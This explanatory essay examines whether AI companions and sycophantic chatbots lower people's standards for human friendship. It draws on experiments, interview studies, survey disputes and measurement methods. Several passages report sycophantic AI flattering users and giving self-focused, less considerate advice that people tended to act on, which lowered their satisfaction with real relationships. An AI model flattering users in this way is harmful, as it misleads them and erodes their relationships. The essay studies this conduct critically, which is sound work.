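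In the third experiment, 592 people each named someone they would normally confide in, discussed a problem with one of the AIs, and then said how they expected a conversation with that confidant to go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood than those who had talked to the neutral one. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations (rough 95% interval 0.02 to 0.34), so the average person in this group expected more effort than about 57% of the neutral group. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations, rough 95% interval 0.10 to 0.42).

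People who feel they have talked enough have one less reason to call the friend at all, which is closer to displacement than to a change in standards. But nobody in the experiment went on to have the conversation, and the friend might have been as easy to talk to as ever. The experiment also had no group that didn't use the AI. A chatbot that refuses to take sides could make a friend seem warm by comparison, which would produce the same difference even if the flattery had no effect.

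### Three weeks of advice

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers included topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship and neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, or what we would see if about one person in five had answered one point lower. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people.

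People with the sycophantic AI still preferred to take personal matters to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral AI. Such preferences may be fairly easy to change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people spent five minutes texting about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human listener, and whether they got the one they had asked for was random. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted preferences even in people who hadn't.

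The satisfaction result calls for some caution because Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. Their main outcomes included how understood people felt by others and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, and neither clearly changed. An effect on one of many secondary measures is more likely to be a fluke, although this one remained significant after a correction for comparing several groups.

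The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, and the questions about satisfaction and social time were in the weekly ones. So we don't know whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it. AI use could also have reduced the time people spent with friends equally in both AI groups, so their equal social time doesn't show that AI has no effect on human contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time socializing than those who gave them up for a day.

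The effect could be larger outside the experiment. People felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on even though it forgot each conversation when it ended, and many current products do remember. The effect also may not be limited to lonely people, since the main effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties. In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

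### Feeling understood by an AI and by people

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to explain the lower satisfaction with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The step they tested was how much more understood people felt by other people than by the AI. This gap averaged 0.56 points with the neutral AI and only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. The researchers estimated that this narrowing accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, or about 0.08 of the 0.19 points. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the difference by itself. The researchers concluded that people became less satisfied because the AI made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did.

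This result is consistent with a contrast effect, but the analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment around it, because people were randomly assigned an AI but not the size of the gap they felt. That gap is the difference between how understood people felt by the AI and how understood they felt by other people. The sycophantic AI clearly made people feel more understood by the AI. Feeling understood by other people is probably related to satisfaction whichever AI someone uses, because people who feel understood by their friends tend to enjoy seeing them. The gap is therefore related to both flattery and satisfaction, and could appear to connect the two even if nobody had compared their friends with a chatbot.

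Satisfaction could also have fallen because people's social lives got worse, rather than because their standards rose. The researchers found that the sycophantic AI gave more self-focused and less considerate advice, and that people were more inclined to act on it. Someone who followed such advice for three weeks could have had more arguments. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. That counts against this explanation, but twelve conversations might have an effect that a single one doesn't.

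A contrast effect is the most natural reading of these results, but it isn't established. A direct question about what people expect of a good friend would have helped test it.

### What this means for generational amnesia

Generational amnesia predicts that people will have less contact but stay as satisfied as before. The experiment didn't find this pattern, so it doesn't support the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because people can't get used to having less company until they have less of it, and three weeks is a very short time for someone's idea of normal to change.

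People may not notice what AI does to their friendships. Researchers could see the difference of 0.19 points only because they compared two large groups. A person whose satisfaction fell by that much would probably not notice, and would have little reason to blame a chatbot if they did. A contrast effect makes surveys more likely to detect a problem, but the people affected might still not know the cause.

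### What people who date an AI say

Unlike satisfaction scores, interviews can show what exactly has changed in people's standards. People in romantic relationships with AI talk the most about their standards, and many say the AI made them expect more.

A change in expectations sometimes seems to be an improvement. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* reports interviews with 16 people who had started a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman's former boyfriend never listened to her, and talking to a chatbot made her realize that she wanted a partner who did. Another, whose AI companion had a possessive personality, said she would now watch for possessiveness in men. A person who has been treated badly may have expected too little to begin with, so expecting more is no cause for concern.

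Other participants wanted things that people can't or shouldn't provide. A 22-year-old man said he wished a partner would be "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. A 19-year-old called Grok the perfect model and human beings imperfect ones, and said the comparison quickly brought out people's bad qualities. A reasonable test is whether an ordinary, decent person could meet the new standard. Such a person could listen but couldn't offer unconditional acceptance at any hour.

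Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community for human–AI romance. At least eight said that relying on the AI had made them less motivated to spend time with friends and family. One woman said she used her AI as a substitute whenever a friend disappointed her: "I am erasing the significance of that person's existence in reality". She said her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse. She still preferred her human partner for problems such as a mortgage. Some participants thought AI could replace friends more easily than partners, which is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' third experiment, where the effects were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative.

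An AI partner can also raise a user's ideal of a partner without meeting that ideal itself. In *Fast-Food Intimacy*, 16 users of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese app Soul complained that it forgot things and declared its love too soon. One 22-year-old student was shocked when it called her by a stranger's name. But she also said it had given her a more idealized image of a partner, and that if she couldn't find someone like him, "maybe I'd rather not date at all".

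Some users say AI companions helped them connect with other people. A 21-year-old in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* called her AI relationship a trial run, and said the AI's pep talks helped her approach people at college who became good friends. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions for *Large Language Lovers*. One said the AI had helped her "to be more social with humans". Three others said letting out their emotions to an AI left them in a better state for the people around them. A participant in Pang and colleagues' study said doing this improved her relationship with her human partner.

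The same person can change both for better and for worse. Another 21-year-old in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said her AI companion had taught her to be more patient when others lashed out. But after so much validation, she found it harder to comfort a friend who was struggling. Asking what she expects of other people would not reveal this change in what she can give them.

Pang and colleagues explain the mixed results by proposing that AI amplifies a person's existing emotional patterns, so that someone who avoids people retreats further and someone who is recovering recovers faster. This is plausible, but they identified the patterns after hearing how things had turned out. The explanation can fit any outcome, so it has little value until researchers can use it to predict one. To do that, they would need to measure people's emotional patterns before those people start using an AI companion.

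None of these interviews can establish that AI caused the changes. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), another study of AI companionship, notes that people's recollections show how they interpret their own use, not what it did to their relationships. Most of the researchers found their participants through online communities for AI companions, where enthusiasts are easier to find than people who tried one for a week. The hopeful accounts deserve the same caution as the worrying ones, since some people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial credited Replika with a benefit that didn't appear in their social health scores. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that studies of such benefits rarely compare AI with other kinds of support, so a club or a counselor might have helped the shy student as much.

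### How higher standards could turn into lower ones

If a contrast effect is the first stage of a fall in standards, the second stage could begin before people get used to having less company. Someone who finds that an AI listens better than any of their friends might start taking their troubles to the AI, and after a while stop seeing listening as part of friendship. They would then ask less of their friends and be satisfied with them again.

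One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 20-year-old woman, may have come to expect less of marriage because of her AI companion. She had never been in a relationship before, and she considered the companion close to her ideal. Nobody she knew compared with him. She said that, having experienced an ideal relationship, she could probably accept whatever marriage her family arranged, "even if it is a marriage without love". She no longer looked to a husband for love, so the comparison did not make her demand more of one. But she had turned to the AI after discovering that her father was unfaithful, so she may already have expected little of marriage.

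By contrast, the Soul user who would rather not date kept a high standard for a partner but considered giving up on finding one. If she gave up, her level of connection would fall first, and her standard might fall only after years of getting used to being single. Both women could end up content with less from other people, but if they were surveyed today about what they wanted in a partner, their answers would be at opposite ends of the scale.

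To show that one stage leads to the other, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and ask separately what they want from other people and what they want from AI. If the two-stage account is right, satisfaction with other people should fall first, followed by contact and standards, and satisfaction should recover as standards fall. The order matters because satisfaction could also recover for harmless reasons. The novelty of the AI might wear off, in which case standards would return to where they began and contact would hold steady. Or people might act on their higher standards and find friends who listen better.

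Such a study would also need a comparison group that uses a less flattering AI or none, since people's expectations of friends and partners change during their twenties anyway. A woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought that people who keep up relationships with both humans and AI get a clearer idea of what humans can realistically do. If she is right, the study should find that the contrast effect fades in people who still see plenty of other people and persists in those who don't.

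No existing study has asked the same people, year after year, how much human connection they regard as enough. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. *Living with AI Companions* covers a longer period and links sustained use to less contact with people. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. That is long enough to see habits change, but two surveys can't show the order in which several changes happened, and people who had lost interest in AI companions may have been less likely to answer the second.

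### Children who have never known anything else

A contrast effect depends on a standard people already have. Everyone in the experiments and interviews had formed one through years of human company before they talked to a chatbot, so an AI could only change it. But an AI could help set the first standard for a child who talks to it from the age of three. That child might grow up impatient with people who don't answer at once, or might never expect people to be good listeners. We can't tell which from the studies of adults.

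The existing research on young children covers much shorter periods. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a few children played with a single AI toy, Curio, in research sessions with adults present. The researchers note that children's expectations of such a toy may shift as they get to know it, and call for studies that follow them over time. The psychologist Mitchell Prinstein has warned the United States Senate about children who form their first models of relationships with an algorithm. But *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) quotes him as warning of "unknown consequences for toddlers' social development", which accurately describes the evidence. If researchers began following three-year-olds now, the children would turn 18 in about 2041.

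## Choosing what to record and from what starting point

A study that follows people for years can use only the questions its researchers asked at the start. If nobody asks people now how much company they consider enough, researchers in 2041 will have to rely on what people remember wanting, and those memories may have changed along with their expectations. Researchers will also need a starting year for comparison, and their choice can determine whether AI companions seem to have done any harm.

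### What the usual measures can show

Each measure below is useful for something, but only the last one asks directly about the standard of connection.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time diary | Minutes spent with other people, in the same unit every year | An hour with a close friend counts the same as an hour of small talk |
| Number of confidants | How many people someone talks to about important matters | Answers depend heavily on the interviewer and on the questions that came before |
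| Whom people turn to first for help | Whether an AI has taken a friend's place for one kind of help | People may guess wrongly about what they would do, and second choices go unrecorded |
| Loneliness scale | A painful gap between the company people have and the company they want | The score stays flat if both fall together |
| Satisfaction with relationships | Whether people are content | The score can fall because friends got worse or because standards rose |
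| How much contact is enough | The standard itself | People may give the answer that makes their own life sound normal |

Time diaries are the best record of how much connection people have. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*, people go through the previous day activity by activity, so they don't have to judge how sociable they are in general. But one day reveals little about one person. Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025) reports that only 30% of people socialized at all on an average day in 2024. The average across everyone was about 35 minutes, so those who did socialize must have spent nearly two hours doing so. The other 70% count as zeros, including many who had seen friends the day before. Diaries can therefore show that young people as a group have less contact than they used to, but not which of them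 have almost none.

The categories in a time-use diary can also hide companionship. Dinner with friends may count as eating unless researchers look at who was there, and an evening with a chatbot would probably count as using a computer. A diary designed for this question would need a separate category for talking to an AI.

Loneliness scales are a poor substitute for a diary, as the weak correlation between loneliness and isolation in UK Biobank suggested. Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* notes that Americans spend more time alone as they get older, but that surveys don't show they are necessarily lonely. The scales are still useful, because loneliness is unpleasant and worth preventing whatever causes it.

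### The confidants dispute

Counting confidants has probably produced a false alarm, even though asking people for actual names seems more solid than asking about their feelings. *Social isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared the 1985 and 2004 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In both rounds, interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. The average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who gave none rose from about 10% to about 25%. The *New York Times* and a popular book on loneliness reported the result, although McPherson and colleagues had been wary of the size of the change.

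Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the survey itself had almost certainly produced the change. When he raised the matter in 2008, the survey's staff found that they had recorded 41 people as naming nobody when their answers were missing. With this error corrected and the answers weighted to represent the population, the share of people naming nobody rose from 8% in 1985 to 23% in 2004, so most of the increase remained.

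Fischer's most persuasive evidence concerned who had supposedly become isolated. These are the shares who named nobody, after the correction but without weighting:

| Group | 1985 | 1987 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.9% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| Married people | 6.6% | 3.6% | 22.2% |
| People with a postgraduate degree | 1.1% | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| People the interviewer rated friendly and interested | 6.0% | 3.7% | 23.7% |
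| Members of four or more types of organization | Not asked | 2.8% | 14.9% |

Random error could easily explain why one in seven enthusiastic club joiners appeared to have nobody to talk to, while it is hard to think of a social change that would. Fischer took the 1985 answers, changed those of a random 20% of people to "no names", and got 27% with no confidants. That is close to the figure recorded in 2004, even though nobody in the simulation had lost a friend.

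Other questions showed changes much smaller than 16 percentage points. About 10% of people never spent a social evening with friends in the mid-1980s, and about 9% around 2004. Asked whom they would turn to first if they felt a bit down, 2% of people said no one in 1986 and 4% in 2002. Of the people recorded as naming nobody in 2004, 80% had said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives outside their home and workplace.

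Researchers still disagree about what went wrong. The question came near the end of the 2004 interview, after a tiring set of questions about organizations that asked members for a group's address and a leader's phone number. People may have learned that giving names led to more questions. But the share naming nobody also quadrupled among people who belonged to no organization and were spared most of those questions. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin examined the interviewers, and their abstract reports that some recorded highly improbable levels of isolation (reprinted in Lewis, 2013, *Buddy system*). Marsden (2001) had already studied this danger for the same survey in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator*.

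The sociologists Byungkyu Lee and Bearman blame the 2004 presidential election. The number of names people gave dropped sharply around the first debate, which suggests that they had begun to take "important matters" to mean politics. Someone who talked to her sister every week about her marriage, but never about Iraq, might then have named no one.

In *Models and Marginals*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears replied to Fischer that any plausible model of the data still showed a downward trend. Fischer's best guess was that networks had changed little and that the true share of people without a confidant was under 10%. The evidence is consistent with a modest decline, but not with a near-tripling of isolation.

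The same question would be even harder to interpret today. Some people who confide mainly in a chatbot would name it, while others would leave it out because the question is about people, and interviewers would need a rule for both cases. If more people then named nobody, they might have lost their confidants or only stopped considering their conversations with friends important. Readers can use Fischer's checks to test a claim that friendship has collapsed since chatbots arrived. The most useful check is to look at a group that should hardly have changed, such as happily married people who don't use AI. If they also seem to have lost their friends, the result is more likely due to the survey than to chatbots.

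### A small set of questions

Five measures would be enough for most studies, two for the level, two for the standard and one for the gap between them.

To measure the level, researchers should use both a one-day diary that records who was present and the question about whom people would turn to first if they felt down. Answers to that question from 1986 and 2002 are available for comparison, provided that researchers keep the old wording and let people answer "an AI". The question also shows displacement more directly than a diary does. A woman who used to ring her brother after a bad day and now opens ChatGPT may lose only ten minutes of human contact a week, which would not show up in a diary, but her answer to the question would change completely.

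To record the standard, they should ask separately how many evenings a month with friends would be enough and how much inconvenience a good friend may reasonably cause. The second question could be concrete, such as whether it is acceptable for a friend to take two days to answer a message.

The fifth measure is a standard loneliness scale, which is worth including because loneliness matters in itself and because older studies used one. If loneliness holds steady, the other four measures show whether nothing changed or whether people's level of connection and their standard for it fell together. Researchers would still have to check separately that people use the scales the same way over time.

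The order of the questions needs as much care as the wording. Someone who has just told an interviewer that she saw friends twice last month may be reluctant to say that she would need to see them eight times to feel that was enough. Researchers could ask a random half of the sample first about how much contact is enough, and the other half first about their own lives. If the two halves answered differently, researchers would learn in the first year that the order affects the answers, before they could mistake that effect for a trend.

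These five measures don't cover every possible harm. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, list four that need research: less socializing, a lower opinion of other people, worse treatment of them, and a loss of social skill through lack of practice. The measures would detect the first and perhaps part of the second. People are poor judges of how they treat others, so measuring the last two would require asking their friends or watching them in conversation.

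### Losses that an average can hide

Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have two hours of human company a week and the other 900 have ten. The average is 9.2 hours. After AI companions arrive, the isolated people lose one of their two hours, and everyone else gains 12 minutes because an assistant handles some of their chores. The average rises to about 9.3 hours. A report that gave only the average would show a slight improvement, although the people with the least company had lost half of it.

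Some evidence suggests that effects do differ in this direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research by Diyi Yang's laboratory on Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being and, according to Stanford (2026), felt lonelier afterward. This counts against the argument that isolated people have the most to gain from a chatbot, but doesn't refute it, since people going through a hard time may both confide more in a chatbot and grow lonelier for other reasons. But if sociable people use AI in addition to their friends while isolated people use it in place of the few they have, inequality in human contact would grow even if the average stayed the same.

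Researchers should divide people by how much human contact they had at the first survey and report each group separately. They should also compare isolated users with equally isolated non-users. Some people who are having a lonely month when a study begins will have more company later whether or not they use a chatbot, and without this comparison researchers could wrongly attribute the change to the chatbot.

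The share of people with almost no contact is hard to measure accurately, and a similar figure was wrong in 2004. When the true share is around 5%, a few careless interviewers can double the measured figure. A claim about isolated people needs consistent results from at least two differently worded questions, and a larger sample than a claim about the average.

### Contact was falling before chatbots

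Americans were spending less time together long before they could talk to ChatGPT. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) uses the latest time-use data to show that average socializing fell from 45 minutes a day to 35 over 20 years. *Survey* (Shannon, 2026) reports an average of 41 minutes a decade ago.

Time spent socializing has fallen by ten minutes, or 22%, since about 2005, and by six minutes, or 15%, since about 2015. Neither figure measures the effect of AI. Four of the ten minutes were lost in the first decade, before chatbots were good enough to confide in. If the decline had continued at that rate, the figure for 2025 would have been 37 minutes, only two more than the actual figure. That two-minute gap would include any effects of the pandemic and changes in phone use as well as AI. This projection is crude, because the trend might not have continued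 in a straight line, but a study that started in 2015 and blamed chatbots for the whole decline would be hard to defend.

A researcher who starts the record later, in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, avoids blaming AI for the earlier decline but treats an already reduced level as normal. Pauly found the same mistake among his fellow fisheries scientists. Researchers can avoid both errors by showing the whole series and marking when chatbots spread, so that readers can see the old trend and any departure from it.

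The year a series ends can matter just as much. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites a study in which the average American's time with friends fell from an hour a day to 20 minutes between 2003 and 2020, while time alone rose from 4.75 hours to 5.5. The two-thirds drop in time with friends is three times the fall in Pandey's figures. Part of the gap is probably because this study counted only time with friends, while Pandey's figures count socializing with anybody. But 2020 was also the year of lockdowns, so it is a very bad year to end a series on.

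The decline was steepest among the young. People aged 15 to 24 went from an hour of socializing a day to 35 minutes. That is about as long as people over 65 spend, and less than people aged 55 to 64, who average about 40 minutes according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). In the 1980s, 88% of teenagers visited friends weekly, compared with 69% more recently, according to an Institute for Family Studies analysis that HomeWord summarizes. Teenagers who took up AI companions in 2025 had already grown up with less company than their parents had at that age, so if they regard little contact as normal, chatbots may have had nothing to do with it.

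Marketplace reported that 30% of people socialized on an average day, "down 8%" from a decade before. If that means percentage points, the share fell from 38% to 30%, and those who did socialize spent about as long at it as before. That would suggest people lost some social time because they had more days with none, rather than because visits got shorter.

The US Surgeon General also warned of a loneliness epidemic in 2023, before chatbots were common enough to have caused the conditions he described.

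### The town without television

Researchers had the same problem with television, and most of them started too late. *A Question of Impact* (Swerdlow, 1981) reports that 98% of American homes had a set by 1981 and that it was virtually impossible to put together a control group. Anyone who had grown up without television was unusual. Most researchers had to compare heavy viewers with light ones, but the heaviest viewers tended to be poorer and less educated, which could by itself explain any differences between the groups.

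The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams found a way around this in 1973, when she heard of a Canadian town that still had no television reception but was about to get it. She called it Notel. McMillen recounts in *The Town Without Television, Part 1* that it had 658 residents and lay in a long valley whose mountains blocked the signal. The residents had petitioned for television, and some had already bought sets. This matters because people who choose to live without a technology may differ from everyone else in ways no survey can fully measure.

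Williams's team also studied two similar towns. Unitel received one Canadian channel, and Multitel received that channel and the three big American networks. Williams describes the study in a paper in Steinbring and Granzberg (1980), *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*. Before the change, the median person watched no television in Notel, 21 hours a week in Unitel and 23 in Multitel. Two years later, the median was 25 hours in all three.

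The comparison towns, Unitel and Multitel, let the researchers separate the effects of television from anything else that might have changed between 1973 and 1975, such as the school curriculum or the difficulty of the test. Children in Notel at first did better than children in the other towns at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Two years later, Notel's scores had fallen to the level of the other towns, whose scores had not changed. Notel's children also became more aggressive in the playground.

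The result closest to AI companionship comes from Williams's 1986 book on the towns, which reported that people of all ages took part less in social, recreational and community activities after television arrived. The book is cited by the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued in 1995 that television was the main suspect in the decline of American civic life.

That is displacement across a whole town, which a study of individual viewers could have missed. If half the members of a bowling league stay home to watch television, the league may close, and members who never bought a set lose their evening out too. But participation measures only how much people socialize, so a modern Notel study would also have to ask them whether they had come to think fewer evenings out were enough.

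A study of one town is weak evidence for a claim about a continent. The economist Benjamin Olken points out that Putnam relied on this study alone to establish that television was a cause. Olken studied many more places in Indonesia and found a similar pattern. Villages that could receive one more television channel had about 7% fewer social groups.

Multitel had more channels and more violent programs than Notel, but after two years its children were less aggressive than Notel's. Williams concluded that a threshold fitted the results better than a steady increase with exposure. If AI companions work the same way, and most of the change comes when people first start confiding in one, comparing heavy and light users could show almost no difference.

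### What can play Notel's part now

Mountains don't block access to chatbots that run on phones, and researchers can't return to 2021 to ask the questions that were missed then. There are four partial substitutes for an isolated comparison group and a 2021 baseline.

Existing survey series are the most valuable, because they began before anyone had an AI companion. The time-use survey covers more than 20 years, and the General Social Survey's questions about social evenings go back further. These surveys record how much people socialize much better than how much they expect to. We know roughly how many minutes Americans spent socializing in 2005, but there seems to be no comparable record of how many they thought were enough. The closest substitute is to interview people now over 50, who formed their idea of friendship before smartphones and chatbots. Their standards may have changed since,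 but interviewing them soon is better than waiting 20 years.

Studying places that adopt AI late would come closest to the design of the Notel study. A region might lag because chatbots handle its language badly or because mobile data is expensive. Researchers could survey it now, along with a similar region where AI is common, and return after two years. The cause of the lag would have to be unrelated to how sociable the residents are, as Notel's mountains were. Poverty and distrust of technology would not qualify, since either could affect friendship directly. Such places may also be catching up quickly, which would leave researchers little time to prepare. Williams had only months before television reached Notel.

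People who don't confide in chatbots are still easy to find, unlike people who didn't watch television in 1981. Pew's figures suggest that few American adults confide in chatbots, so most of the adult population could still serve as a comparison group. But abstainers chose to abstain, so they may differ from users in other ways, and many have friends who use chatbots this way. If those friends call less often, the abstainers lose contact too, and comparing the two groups will understate AI's effect on both.

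Researchers can take a first measurement from children who have never talked to an AI. These children would have to be very young, since most of those in Common Sense Media's census already used AI. Even a two-year-old isn't fully comparable to a child in Notel, because her parents may be talking to a chatbot while she plays. Researchers should therefore record the parents' use as well.

All of these studies should also record birth year. Putnam found that Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 civic associations each, compared with about 1.1 for those born in the late 1960s, after adjusting for education. Most of the decline came from less active generations replacing more active ones, and it took decades to show because the older, more active people were still being counted in the average. If AI companions mainly change people who grow up with them, the national average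 could look normal until the 2050s, but results separated by birth year would show the difference as soon as the first of them reached adulthood.

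## Telling changed lives from changed standards

If people connect less with their friends but also come to expect less, their satisfaction with friendship can stay the same and hide both changes. Medical researchers know this problem well, because patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life.

### Response shift

Response shift is a change in how someone uses a rating scale, so that the same answer no longer means the same thing. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes the 1979 education study that the term comes from. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after a program designed to make them less so, yet they said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had begun to judge their own dogmatism by a different standard.

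In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) applied the idea of response shift to patients adapting to illness. They argued that patients may change their internal standards, their values or their understanding of what they are rating.

Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. Similarly, a man who sees friends twice a month might rate his social life at 4 just after leaving college, and at 7 after a winter of seeing nobody.

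Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of what a person is rating matters to them. A woman might once have judged her friends by whether they visited when she was ill, and now judge them by how quickly they answer messages. Her rating could rise even though her friends behave exactly as before.

Reconceptualization is a change in what people think a concept such as friendship means. A teenager who has two close friends might start counting her AI companion as a third. This form is especially relevant to AI because people might see an AI companion as a friend, while few ever saw their television that way.

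Vanier and colleagues say response shift occurs when a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain the change in people's answers. Whether that makes an answer wrong depends on what researchers want to measure. The woman whose dinners with friends fell from eight a month to two may be as content as before, in which case her answers mislead only researchers who use them to judge how much company she has.

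Medical researchers usually want to correct for response shift so they can see whether a treatment worked. In research on AI companions, recalibration is also part of what people worry about, so researchers need to measure it as well as correct for it.

### Re-rating the past

One way to measure recalibration is to ask people to rate their past again by their current standard. Suppose the woman with the dinners gives her social life a 7 in 2026 and another 7 in 2036. Researchers then ask her to rate 2026 again, and she gives it a 10. By her current standard, her social life has fallen from 10 to 7. The three-point difference between her two ratings of 2026 is an estimate of how far her standard has moved.

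This works only if she remembers 2026 accurately and uses the same standard for both ratings she gives in 2036. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested both conditions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy. After treatment, the patients also re-rated the week before their first interview, typically about six weeks earlier.

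When patients re-rated their earlier condition, in 102 of 162 cases they had a different period in mind or described it differently than they had at the time. One man answered about his life before his cancer diagnosis. Patients also changed their standard of comparison more often between the two ratings they gave on the same day (83 times) than between the ratings before and after treatment (70 times). The researchers concluded that re-rating may replace "one set of biases with another".

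More recent research has not solved this. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method can separate a changed standard from a faulty memory. People may also infer the past from a theory about it. Someone who believes chatbots have ruined friendship could rate 2026 a 10 no matter what her life was like then.

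Ten years will probably cause more trouble than six weeks. Researchers who had kept the woman's 2026 diary could show it to her and ask her to rate that month, so she wouldn't have to remember how often she went out. But no version of the method can compare generations, because someone born in 2020 has no memory of 1995 to re-rate.

### Testing questions across cohorts

Researchers can also test whether survey questions work the same way for different cohorts. If an older and a younger person are equally lonely, they should tend to give the same answer to each question on a loneliness scale. If they tend to answer a question differently, it means something different to each of them.

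In a common model, the expected answer to a question is a + bL, where L is the person's loneliness, b is how strongly the answer depends on loneliness, and a is the expected answer when L is zero. Researchers fit the model to each cohort and check whether a and b are the same in all of them.

The results so far are mixed. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, a review of the eight most common scales, reports that short versions of the UCLA scale worked the same way across ages in Germany, the United States and Britain, but the full 20-question version did so only partly. In a Norwegian study, *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife*, two of five questions did not work the same way over time, including "I can find companionship when I want it". Someone with an AI companion could truthfully agree with that even if they had no person to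 call.

These tests can detect a question that has drifted from the others, but not a drift shared by all of them. Suppose a younger cohort is as lonely as an older one but has lower standards, so that its answer to every question is a + b(L − k), where L is loneliness. Its answers would be the same if its standards matched the older cohort's and it were less lonely by k. A scale could therefore pass every test while people's standards fell. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, make a related criticism of tests that compare each question with the average of the rest. Researchers using these tests treat a question as suspect when they check it, but as trustworthy when they check the others.

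### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed asking respondents to rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate several invented people, each described in a short passage called an anchoring vignette. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two groups rate the same invented person differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

Researchers tried this in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. They asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents also rated five hypothetical people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who had the most say, supported an opposition candidate likely to win on the issue. Moses, who had the least, couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared and suffered "in silence".

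Taken at face value, the answers showed that people in China had more say than people in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. The vignettes reversed this result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. The Chinese respondents had reported more say because they needed less of it to call it "a little" or "some".

King and colleagues also checked self-reports of eyesight against an eye chart. People in China and Slovakia described their eyesight as about equally good, but the chart showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. After correction with vignettes, the self-reports also showed worse eyesight among the Chinese respondents.

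The same method could compare cohorts. In the invented example below, two cohorts use a scale from 1 to 5 to rate their own connection and that of a hypothetical person who sees two friends a month.

| Cohort (invented figures) | Own connection | Person who sees two friends a month | Own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3 | 2 | Above that person |
| Younger | 3 | 4 | Below that person |

In an ordinary survey, the two cohorts would appear equally well connected. The vignette shows that the older cohort has more connection than the person described and the younger cohort has less. It also shows that their standards differ, since the younger cohort considers seeing two friends a month fairly good and the older cohort poor.

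One vignette can show which cohort sees more friends, but not how many more. Suppose both cohorts also rate a person who sees no friends, and the older cohort gives that person a 1 and the younger a 2. Seeing two friends a month then adds one point on the older cohort's scale, so its own rating of 3 corresponds to four friends a month. It adds two points on the younger cohort's scale, so that cohort's own 3 corresponds to one friend a month. This calculation also assumes that ratings rise in a straight line with the number of friends.

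Even the simple comparison depends on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the described person. It would fail if people were embarrassed to call their own social life poor but not a stranger's.

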